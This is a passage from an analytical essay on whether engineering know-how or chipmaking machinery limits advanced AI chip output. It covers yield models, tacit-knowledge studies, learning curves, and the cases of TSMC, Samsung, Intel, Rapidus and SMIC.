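# Is engineering know-how or machinery the binding constraint on advanced AI chip production?

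## How advanced chips are made and what a binding constraint is

AI chips are processors that carry out the huge matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. The most powerful ones are made with the newest commercial manufacturing processes, which only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States run in volume. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is some generations behind them. A chip factory, or fab, holds machines worth billions of dollars and employs thousands of people who know how to keep those machines producing. Analysts disagree about whether the machines or the know-how limits output. The question matters to governments, which control exports of chipmaking machines, sometimes restrict where engineers may work, and worry about a war over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs. Put bluntly, the question is how many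 working AI chips would come out if an army held the fabs but not the engineers.

### From design to packaged processor

Most AI chips are designed by companies that own no fab. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design processors and pay a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, to produce them, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP on sales of chipmaking machines to China. The designers work from the foundry's process design kit, a set of files describing what shapes the process can print and how the resulting transistors will behave. TSMC has given customers around 4,000 of these kits over the years, according to its annual report for 2025. Because designers fit their work to one foundry's kit, moving a chip designed for TSMC's 3 nm process (the "nm" is a generation name, no longer a measurement) to another company's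 fab means redoing much of the work. The finished design is used to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. Someone who seized a fab with its masks still there could go on printing those designs, but a new design would need new masks and people who can make them.

The wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 cm across, then goes through a long series of stages that repeat for each layer of the chip. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, by the Dutch lithography company ASML, describes the main ones. In deposition, a machine lays a thin film over the whole surface. Another machine spins on photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nm or, for the finest layers, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Developing the resist leaves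 a stencil, and an etching machine cuts away the material the stencil doesn't cover. In some passes, a machine instead fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Between these stages, other machines clean, polish and inspect the wafer.

A modern advanced wafer may go through the lithography cycle 80 or more times, according to *Semiconductor device manufacture*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional society, and each pattern has to line up with the one beneath it to within nanometres. Fabs without EUV can still print fine layers by exposing them several times (multi-patterning), but this adds steps. *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from MKS, a supplier of components for chipmaking machines, puts the total at hundreds of steps, each of which must be nearly perfect. Small losses compound over that many steps. If 500 steps each ruined one chip in a thousand, about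 61% of the chips would survive, compared with 95% if each ruined one in ten thousand.

The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that five companies supply 80–85% of the market for these machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, ASML has about 83% of lithography sales and is the only company that sells EUV machines. Applied Materials, an American firm, sells almost every class of machine except lithography. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with both and makes the equipment that coats wafers with resist and develops it. The American firm KLA makes the inspection and measurement tools that fabs use to check the other machines' work. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, and one EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of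 dollars.

The loop ends with a wafer that holds a few dozen large processors or several hundred small ones. Testers probe them electrically, and Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* describes how the company sends the test data back to the teams that run the earlier steps. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies, and each goes onto a base that connects it to other components. TechTarget lists these stages as dicing and assembly.

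Unlike a phone chip, an AI processor must at this stage be placed beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because ordinary memory cannot supply data fast enough. HBM comes from the fabs of memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, puts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired layer. By May 2026 more than 98% of packages came out good, according to New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium*, so most of the waste at TSMC now happens earlier, on the wafer. Even if the captured fab ran well, an occupier who could not obtain HBM would have finished dies but no usable AI processors.

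### Who works in a fab

TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists 83,825 employees at the end of that year: 40,477 professionals (mostly engineers), 24,404 technicians, 10,207 assistant engineers and clerical staff, and 8,737 managers. Almost half had a master's degree. The total has since passed 90,000, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Robots on overhead tracks carry the wafers in a modern fab, so operators and technicians mostly monitor the machines and keep them supplied. Much of the remaining work is diagnosing problems.

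Fab engineers specialise narrowly. TSMC's recruiting notice for its American fabs lists process engineers under nine specialities, including lithography, etching, wet cleaning and several kinds of deposition. A process engineer manages the recipe for a step, meaning its gas, power, temperature and time settings. Equipment engineers, who specialise along nearly the same lines, install the machines, respond to their alarms and try to prevent breakdowns. Yield engineers look for defects on the production line. Integration engineers make the separate steps work together in one chip. TSMC describes them in another notice as coordinators who take a customer's requirements back to the fab and work through them with each engineering unit.

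The last group, field service engineers, work for the machine makers, so an army that detained every TSMC employee in Taiwan would still not control their employers. They install, repair and tune equipment inside the customer's fab. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* mentions support engineers who now use AI in the field to diagnose machines and plan preventive maintenance.

A hypothetical fault shows how the jobs fit together. Suppose final tests find that chips near the wafer's edge run slow. An integration engineer suspects that some wires are too thin and works out which dozen steps could have thinned them. A yield engineer pulls wafers from the line at those steps, measures them, and traces the problem to one of twenty etching chambers. A process engineer compares that chamber's recipe with the others, finds no difference, and hands the problem to an equipment engineer, who finds a worn ring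 and calls the maker's service engineer for the part. None of them could have fixed the fault alone, and each day's delay means more bad wafers. In a job notice for process engineers in Taiwan, TSMC (2026) asks for "frequent fab presence" and for people who can work with the device, integration, yield and manufacturing teams and with outside suppliers. Job notices are advertisements, so they are only modest evidence of how the work is done, though TSMC has little reason to invent that requirement.

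### Know-how and tacit knowledge

Know-how means everything such people know about making a process work. Part of it is codified, meaning it is recorded in documents, recipes, drawings or software. The rest is tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell".

His example in an earlier paper is riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may ride well even with a wrong theory of it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, extends the point from bodily skills to recognition. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they cannot use the lists until they have learnt from a teacher at the bedside what a disease looks like. Reading a wafer map, a picture of which dies on a wafer have failed, is a close parallel in chipmaking.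 An experienced yield engineer may glance at a ring or a streak of dead chips and name the kind of machine that caused it, long before she could list the features she recognised.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be partly analyzed. He granted that motion studies can pick out the separate movements in a skill, which helps in training. But he claimed that a learner who has mastered those movements still has to discover the knack of combining them, and that an instruction works only through an intelligent effort by the person following it. If he is right, a new crew could fail for a while even with fab manuals that were accurate on every page.

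How long "a while" lasts depends on which kind of tacit knowledge is missing. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, divides it more usefully into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason", for example because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. In a fab, it might be a technician's habit of running three dummy wafers through a certain chamber after each cleaning, which is not in any manual because everyone on the shift already does it.

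Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. In a fab, an example is the feel for seating a seal in a vacuum chamber so that it neither leaks nor sheds particles. Collins thinks science could in principle explain this kind too, even if the explanation would not help the technician.

Collective tacit knowledge is a group's shared sense of what counts as right. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baking, but the judgement of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats it. Fab staff make similar judgements daily, such as whether to stop a line because a measurement has drifted for two days but is still within its limits. They consider what the integration team will tolerate, which customer is waiting and what happened last time. Collins sees no way, with current knowledge, to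 write collective tacit knowledge down.

He adds that the three usually occur together and feel alike to people who lack them, since in each case the learner needs contact with someone who knows. (He came to the subject by studying how scientists learnt to build a new kind of laser.) Observers who see a new crew struggle at a captured fab may therefore conclude that the missing skill is deep and slow to acquire, when much of it may be relational and a few cooperative veterans could pass it on in conversation.

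### Counting working chips

Output has a simple formula:

working chips = wafers started × chips per wafer × yield

Skill most directly affects yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The number of wafers started depends mostly on machines, and the number of chips per wafer depends on geometry. A 30 cm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², enough for roughly 65 processors of 8 cm² or about 640 phone chips of 1 cm², not counting partial chips at the rim.

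IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* gives the simplest model, in which defects fall on the wafer at random and independently, and any one of them kills the chip it lands on:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The share of chips with no killing defects is exp(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of killing defects per square centimetre. This follows from the Poisson distribution, because a chip collects A × D defects on average. A mature leading-edge process has a defect density of about 0.1, which gives a yield of 90% for a 1 cm² phone chip and 45% for an 8 cm² AI processor. At a defect density of 0.5, those yields fall to 61% and 2%. The increase in defects therefore cuts the output of working phone chips by a third and that of working AI processors by about 96%.

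Real defects cluster because a flaking machine part showers particles on one area. Clustered defects ruin fewer chips than the same number spread out. *Design Verification & Testing*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, shows a wafer of 22 chips on which the same number of defects leaves 12 good chips when they are spread out and 17 when they are clustered. A common yield formula that accounts for clustering, also given in *Redundancy Yield Model for SRAMs*, is Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α), where a small α means strong clustering. The table sets α to 2 for illustration.

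| Chip | Defects per cm² | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects | Good chips per wafer (random / clustered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 51% | 29 / 33 |
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 1 / 7 |
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 580 / 580 |
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 390 / 410 |

Salvage narrows the gap further. An AI processor consists largely of identical computing cores, so makers can switch off dead cores and still sell the chip. If a design could survive any one defect, the random-defect model would give a yield of 81% at a density of 0.1 and 9% at 0.5. If it could survive any two, the figures would be 95% and 24%, shrinking the gap from 25-fold to fourfold. These yields are too high, since some defects hit circuits that have no spare. The model also omits chips that have no defect but fail because their transistors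 are too slow or too leaky, which IEEE counts separately as parametric yield. A crew that let its recipes drift would lose chips this way too, and the formulas above would not include those losses.

AI has made the sensitivity of big chips to defects more important. SemiWiki reports TSMC figures of an elevenfold rise in wafers for AI accelerators between 2022 and 2026, and a sixfold rise in shipments of chips larger than 5 cm².

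### What it means for a constraint to bind

The term "binding constraint" is common in development economics. Rodrik argues in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that not all constraints bind equally and that a sensible government looks for the most serious one. For chip production, the definition can be stricter. The binding constraint is the input that currently limits output, so only more of that input would raise output.

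If a fab has machines for 10,000 wafers a month but only enough skilled engineers to keep 6,000 within specification, it makes 6,000. More machines would add nothing, while more engineers would raise output until it reached 10,000, when machines would become the binding constraint. Growth economists have noticed the same pattern in whole countries. *Beyond the Financial Crisis*, a paper on African economies, describes development as a sequence in which a new constraint emerges whenever a government relieves the old one.

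Yield complicates this, because a fab with poor skill and plenty of machines can still raise output by running more wafers, even if it discards most of the chips. Suppose an occupier starts 10,000 wafers a month at a defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre. The random-defect model gives about 12,000 good AI processors. Doubling the machines raises that to 24,000, while halving the defect density raises it to 88,000. With clustered defects, the starting figure is 72,000 and the two changes give closer results, 144,000 and 162,000. Under the random model, a 1% cut in defect density raises output by about A × D per cent, where A is chip area and D is defect density, while a 1% increase in wafers raises it by 1%. Cutting defects therefore gives the better return once A × D exceeds 1. That threshold is 0.125 defects per square centimetre for an 8 cm² chip (0.25 with the clustering in the table)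 and 1 for a 1 cm² phone chip. Poor skill therefore hurts AI processor production at defect densities that a maker of phone chips could tolerate.

This comparison of percentages leaves out what each percentage costs. Defect density is also an imperfect measure of know-how, since a newer machine or a purer chemical lowers it too. Still, the comparison suggests that when no single input limits output completely, the question to ask is how much more a given actor could produce at a given time by improving each input. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2008), in *Growth Diagnostics*, made variation between countries central to their method, and chipmaking varies at least as much. SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines, may be short of an input that Samsung and Intel, which own them, have in abundance.

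### Running, ramping and developing

The binding constraint also depends on the task. When a process is already installed, the recipes are in the machines and the masks have been made, but staff must keep the process steady as parts wear and materials vary. An occupier of Taiwan's fabs would face this task within days, and would at first have the best machinery in the world. TSMC puts its annual capacity for 2025 at over 17 million wafers of all generations, so even a small surviving fraction would be large by most countries' standards.

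Ramping the process elsewhere means bringing a new fab up to volume and normal yield with new machines, a new building and many new people. TSMC does this constantly, using its own veterans. Its 2 nm process entered mass production in the last quarter of 2025, and the company said that five 2 nm fabs would begin their ramps in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). A TSMC chart described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* shows the defect density of each recent generation falling steeply from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. TSMC attributes this rapid fall to production volume and to the variety of products on the line, which expose faults sooner. If so, engineers learn by running wafers, and a firm without enough machines also learns slowly. What looks like a lack of skill during a ramp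 may therefore result from a shortage of machines.

Developing the next node, or generation of process, is different work from running an existing one, and is done partly by different people. TSMC does most of its development of new logic processes centrally, while individual fabs improve the processes they already run. It spent NT$246 billion on research in 2025, 6.5% of its revenue. New generations also draw on old ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, A14, the successor to 2 nm, can probably use what engineers learnt in developing and ramping 2 nm. An occupier who could not develop new nodes would still have 2 nm fabs, which would stay close to the leading edge until TSMC's competitors, or TSMC's own engineers working abroad, brought the next generation into volume production.

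## The case that know-how is the constraint

People who think know-how is the binding constraint doubt that an occupier could keep those 2 nm fabs running. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, compared Taiwan with Ukraine in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 interview. Ukraine's farmland and gas would be worth having even if nobody lived there, he said, but "Taiwan's value is its workforce." He thought rebuilding the factories would be easier than retraining the engineers, and that Taiwan would lose almost all its value to the supply chain if the engineers stopped performing under an occupation. He also thought countries that tried to replace TSMC with new fabs of their own, without its engineers, would have to relearn what TSMC keeps secret and would be at least a decade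 behind.

TSMC's leaders seem to hold a milder version of this view. In the same interview Hassan Khan, a specialist in engineering and public policy, recalled the company's chairman or one of his colleagues saying that TSMC could build fabs abroad, but that the centre of its knowledge was in Taiwan, where its best engineers could walk into any fab that had a problem. By Khan's account, engineers sent to Arizona took two days to get there and arrived jet-lagged. Khan was paraphrasing from memory, and Breckenfeld worked for a lobby, so neither statement is strong evidence on its own. Some of the best evidence comes from technologies far smaller than a fab, where one sociologist could interview nearly everyone involved.

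### Lasers and sapphire crystals

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that works with gas at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, so the builder has to spread the discharge evenly and keep each pulse very short. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days.

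The British laboratories had journal articles, drafts and internal reports to work from. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one working. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a long stay. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

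Secrecy was part of the reason. Scientists who saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. But the experts also didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes builders who had only a circuit diagram. They naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Experts could also overestimate how much a detail mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a British group found the job impossible. Another group got a laser working with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an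 American group did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

His later study of sapphire gives better evidence on how long such learning takes. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for detecting gravitational waves. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that a group at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, while nobody elsewhere had got much above 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither week produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a crystal Chekhov had left behind, then learnt from him that it was a poor one. He returned with another piece in the summer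 of 1999. After about 90 hours working together in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million.

Chekhov hung his crystals on short lengths of very fine, greased silk thread, while the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. The Russians' book mentioned a fatty film, such as pork fat, but words could not convey the right amount. Chekhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and only some of the Glasgow physicists turned out to have suitable skin for this. The Glasgow group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. His team used to accept a reading after a morning's work, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

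Collins acknowledges that the TEA laser is untypically suitable for his thesis, and that he chose it partly because its skills were new and visible. A British laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building an improved version, so reinvention was possible. An Australian group reported matching the Russian sapphire results in 1999 by using tungsten wire. Nature's 2014 editorial *A little knowledge*, which retells the sapphire story, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

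In these studies, knowledge spread quickly once an expert cooperated. The Glasgow group had failed repeatedly without the Russians but succeeded after about three weeks with them, and one of the group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. But a fab has hundreds of steps and several specialists for each type of machine, so the occupier of a captured fab might need dozens of experts like Chekhov, all willing to talk.

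The second is that Collins's physicists were trying to copy an apparatus that stood somewhere else. An army occupying Hsinchu would have the original machines, already set up correctly and with the recipes stored in them. Its problem would be keeping them working. The laser study has little evidence on that beyond one physicist's remark that laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because they worked perhaps one day in five.

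### Whether a technology can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists of science, took the idea much further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if weapons design stopped, and no new generation learnt it from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A state that later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like reinvention.

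Their evidence was the history of how the weapons developed and spread, and designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing a weapon would be no challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering that proved harder than the physicists had expected. The case is close to the dispute about chips, because the physicists had assumed that machinery was the constraint and know-how turned out to be a second one.

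The Los Alamos story is better evidence of the difficulty of doing something first than of repeating it, because later builders know it can be done. A physicist who built helium-neon lasers told Collins that they take so much patience to start that nobody would believe in them without having seen one work, but that once you know, you can do it.

Critics can also point to the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified information, which they did. Their success counts against a strong version of the uninvention argument, but less against the claim about engineering, since Los Alamos had also expected designing a bomb on paper to be easy.

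The disagreement has since narrowed to how long relearning would take. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Christopher Ford, who accepts that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. But Ford thinks a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

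If a war over Taiwan scattered TSMC's engineers or led them to refuse to work, TSMC's way of making advanced chips might disappear, though Samsung and Intel would go on making them. Chipmaking probably depends more on continuous practice than bomb-making does, because an arsenal needs a limited number of working devices, while a fab has to get hundreds of steps right on every wafer, every day.

### Three companies with much the same machines

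Samsung, Intel and TSMC all buy their lithography machines from ASML and most of their other equipment from the same few suppliers. If machinery alone determined results, the three should get similar ones. Their results differ, although the published figures are poorly sourced. *三雄爭霸* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese commentary from September, compares the three but gives no source for its yields. *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* (鲍) relays a report of 28 September 2026 by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz, which quotes industry insiders on Samsung.

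| Company | 2 nm-class process | Volume production | Reported yield, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | Since the last quarter of 2025 | 65–75% (陳) |
| Intel | 18A | Under way in Arizona, mainly for Intel's own processors | 55–65% (陳) |
| Samsung | SF2 | Phone processor on sale since early 2026 | 40–50% (陳); nearly 60% (鲍) |

The two yields may refer to chips of different sizes. In the random-defect model, a 60% yield on a 1 cm² chip and a 70% yield on a 0.7 cm² chip imply the same defect density, about 0.5 per square centimetre. If both yields refer to 1 cm² chips, the gap would be proportionally larger on an AI processor. An 8 cm² processor with no spare cores would have yields of 1.7% and 5.8% at the corresponding defect densities, more than a threefold difference. With the clustering used earlier, the yields would be 9% and 15%.

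Design choices also complicate the comparison. In the newest transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. Samsung adopted this design at 3 nm, while TSMC waited until 2 nm. Samsung still seems to have fallen behind at 2 nm despite having a generation's more experience with the new transistor, which is reasonable evidence that TSMC has special skill. A sceptic would answer that Samsung's managers took on a difficult change early. Intel did something similar at 18A by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, a step that TSMC is postponing until its A16 process. A lower yield on a more ambitious process may reflect a risky management decision more than any lack of skill on the factory floor.

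The best evidence in these reports concerns only Samsung. Insiders put its 2 nm yield at about 30% in the middle of 2025, in the fifties by January 2026, about 55% in August and close to 60% in late September. If those figures refer to the same chip, the defect density fell by more than half in about fifteen months. Better machines may have helped, but much of the improvement presumably came from engineers finding and removing faults. For most of that time, more know-how would have raised Samsung's output a good deal. The yield figures also don't measure power use. In some tests Samsung's first 2 nm phone processor used more power than a rival chip from Qualcomm, and Samsung's engineers are now working on power and heat.

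Customers have reportedly booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity into 2028, and in early December Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, reported that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung instead. So TSMC has the know-how but is short of fabs and machines, while Samsung's position depends on its yield. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, makes the same point about Samsung's new Texas fab, where competitive yields would help decide whether the company can turn big orders into a comeback.

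Even so, weak yields haven't shut Samsung or Intel out. Both sell chips from 2 nm-class processes, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, expected Samsung's contract chipmaking business to approach full use in the second half of 2026. Chang (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, reported in July that TSMC's lead at 2 nm was growing and that Intel's next process, 14A, had slipped beyond 2030, while 陳 still expects 14A to reach trial and then volume production in 2027–2028. Either way, for companies with tens of thousands of experienced staff, having less know-how than TSMC seems to mean a delay of one to several years and a much smaller share of the market. An occupier would start without such a workforce, so its difficulties would probably be at least this great.

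### Moving a process to Arizona and to Hokkaido

TSMC's Arizona fab is a test of whether the company can transfer its know-how outside Taiwan. Many observers expected the project to fail, reasoning that chipmaking rewards experience and scale. Goldberg (2024), a Yale economist, noted that September that the plant was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets. Two years earlier, Breckenfeld described Taiwanese engineers coming over to run the fab and ASML sending people to help. A company can evidently move much of its know-how by moving the people who have it, which somewhat weakens the claim that TSMC's knowledge is rooted in Taiwan. But the plant's progress doesn't show that the building and machines would have worked without those people.

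Older evidence suggests that such transfers succeed but lose some knowledge. IBM engineers wrote in 1982 that the company's plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly compared faults in the same memory chip, and that yields rose at both. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of how yields improve, found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it and is lost when the process moves.

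Rapidus, a Japanese startup, has a harder task because it has no sister plant to copy. Japan's government had put 2.6 trillion yen into it by June 2026 (TechNews, *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*, 2026). Rapidus bought its 2 nm process from IBM, which supplies know-how but does no manufacturing of its own (HardverFokusz.hu, *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás*, 2026). The pilot line in Hokkaido started in April 2025. By July 2026 Rapidus had EUV running and a 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to buying in volume (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

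Rapidus then had trouble with SRAM, the fast memory in every processor, which packs transistors very tightly. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, wrote in November that the company had working transistors but was finding it considerably harder to integrate them into working cells. AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) puts the deadline for that step in the summer, so Rapidus would be some months late. The company replied that it still expects to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

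A further delay came on 3 December. Rapidus will make its standard 2 nm chips first and put off full-scale production of high-performance AI chips until fiscal 2028 or later, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). The immediate cause is the more complex design kit for the AI chips, and an executive blamed customers' growing demands.

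Rapidus is a strong example for the know-how case. It has the money, the EUV machines and a licensed process, but it cannot yet make one of the basic parts of a processor. IBM's position resembles that of the people in Collins's study who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, although IBM's researchers have made working transistors. Nineteen months is a short time, however, to bring up a first line from nothing, and Samsung's yield was only 30% in mid-2025 after decades in the business. So far, Rapidus shows that a process and a set of machines are not enough to produce a working fab within two years. It could still succeed by 2028 or 2030, in which case the missing know-how would have delayed Japan by several years and cost it a great deal of money.

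### Learning by running wafers

If know-how grows with production, someone ought to be able to measure it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, made the classic attempt, with quarterly data on firms' shipments of seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. They inferred costs from prices with a model of competition, and assumed that a firm's cost falls as its experience grows:

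cost ∝ E^β, where E = own output + α × (rest of its country's output) + γ × (rest of the world's output)

A firm's experience is measured by cumulative output, both its own and its rivals'. Each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 20% on average, with a range from 10% to 27% across chip generations. A chip made by a rival adds about a third as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, and it hardly matters whether the rival is at home or abroad (the two estimates average 0.28 and 0.32). Since the rest of the world usually made more than three times as much as any single firm, rivals' output contributed more to a typical firm's experience than its own output did.

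These numbers allow a rough test of whether TSMC could have gained its lead without any special talent. TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 5.9%. Suppose their cumulative outputs stood in the same proportion. If firms learnt only from their own production, a 20% learning rate would make Samsung's costs about 2.2 times TSMC's. If each unit made by a rival added 0.3 times as much experience as a unit of a firm's own, Samsung's costs would be about 32% higher. One quarter's market shares are a crude stand-in for experience at 2 nm, and the learning rates come from memory chips of several decades ago. But a company that differed from TSMC only in having lower volume would still have noticeably higher costs. Customers choose the foundry with the better yields, so Samsung's small share may be both a result and a cause of its weaker yields.

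This doesn't refute the case for know-how, because volume helps when engineers learn from it, as they do during TSMC's ramps. But the data in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggest that the learning curve comes from deliberate work on yields and costs, not automatically from volume.

Newer estimates broadly support the 20% figure. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimates learning of around 22% from 2004–2019 industry data, again with large spillovers across borders. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a study of memory chips, found smaller effects after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found faster learning early in a chip's life.

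Studies differ on whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with memory chips carried over usefully in only two of seven cases, and at one generation seven inexperienced firms entered the market while five left. If that held for AI processors, each new node would give newcomers a fairly fresh start, and TSMC's long record would be less of an advantage than it seems. But Goldberg and colleagues found that learning does carry over between technologies within the same foundry. Their data are more recent and closer to AI processors, so TSMC's advantage is probably real.

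They also report that no country outside the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, whether through investment, joint research or licences. They list hiring engineers across borders among the likely channels for this technology, and stress that firms can deliberately close these channels. That fits China's slow progress towards the frontier, although SMIC's lack of EUV machines could also explain it.

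An occupier would start on the steepest part of the learning curve. A crew that went from 1,000 wafers to 8,000 would double its experience three times, and if costs fell 20% with each doubling, they would roughly halve. A captured fab with enough supplies could run that many wafers in weeks. But if the learning comes from deliberate experiments, the crew would need people who could trace a bad wafer to its cause and decide what to change for the next one. Operators who knew only how to start the machines would learn little from the same 8,000 wafers.

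## The case that machinery is the constraint

SMIC already employs many people who can trace a bad wafer to its cause. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, credited it with a strong pool of Chinese engineers and many recruits who had worked for TSMC. It also has money. The state-run Global Times reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and a net profit more than double the previous year's (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Its customers kept its fabs running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, think that capacity limits China's AI chips more immediately than design skill does.

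SMIC makes advanced chips in limited numbers, at about half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm process. People who think machinery is the binding constraint attribute this to the machines SMIC cannot buy. American pressure has kept ASML from selling any EUV machine to China, and Dutch rules also bar some of the better immersion DUV machines. SMIC is the best test of this position, at least for the years up to about 2030, because no other company comes so close to having everything except the machines.

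### Printing fine lines without EUV

A lithography machine can't print lines closer together than a limit set by its light and its lens:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on how hard the fab pushes the process, with a physical minimum of 0.25. Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With 193 nm light and a k of 0.28, the smallest pitch they can print is about 80 nm. At the same k, the limit for a standard EUV machine, which uses 13.5 nm light and has an NA of 0.33, is about 23 nm, though in practice fabs print somewhat coarser lines.

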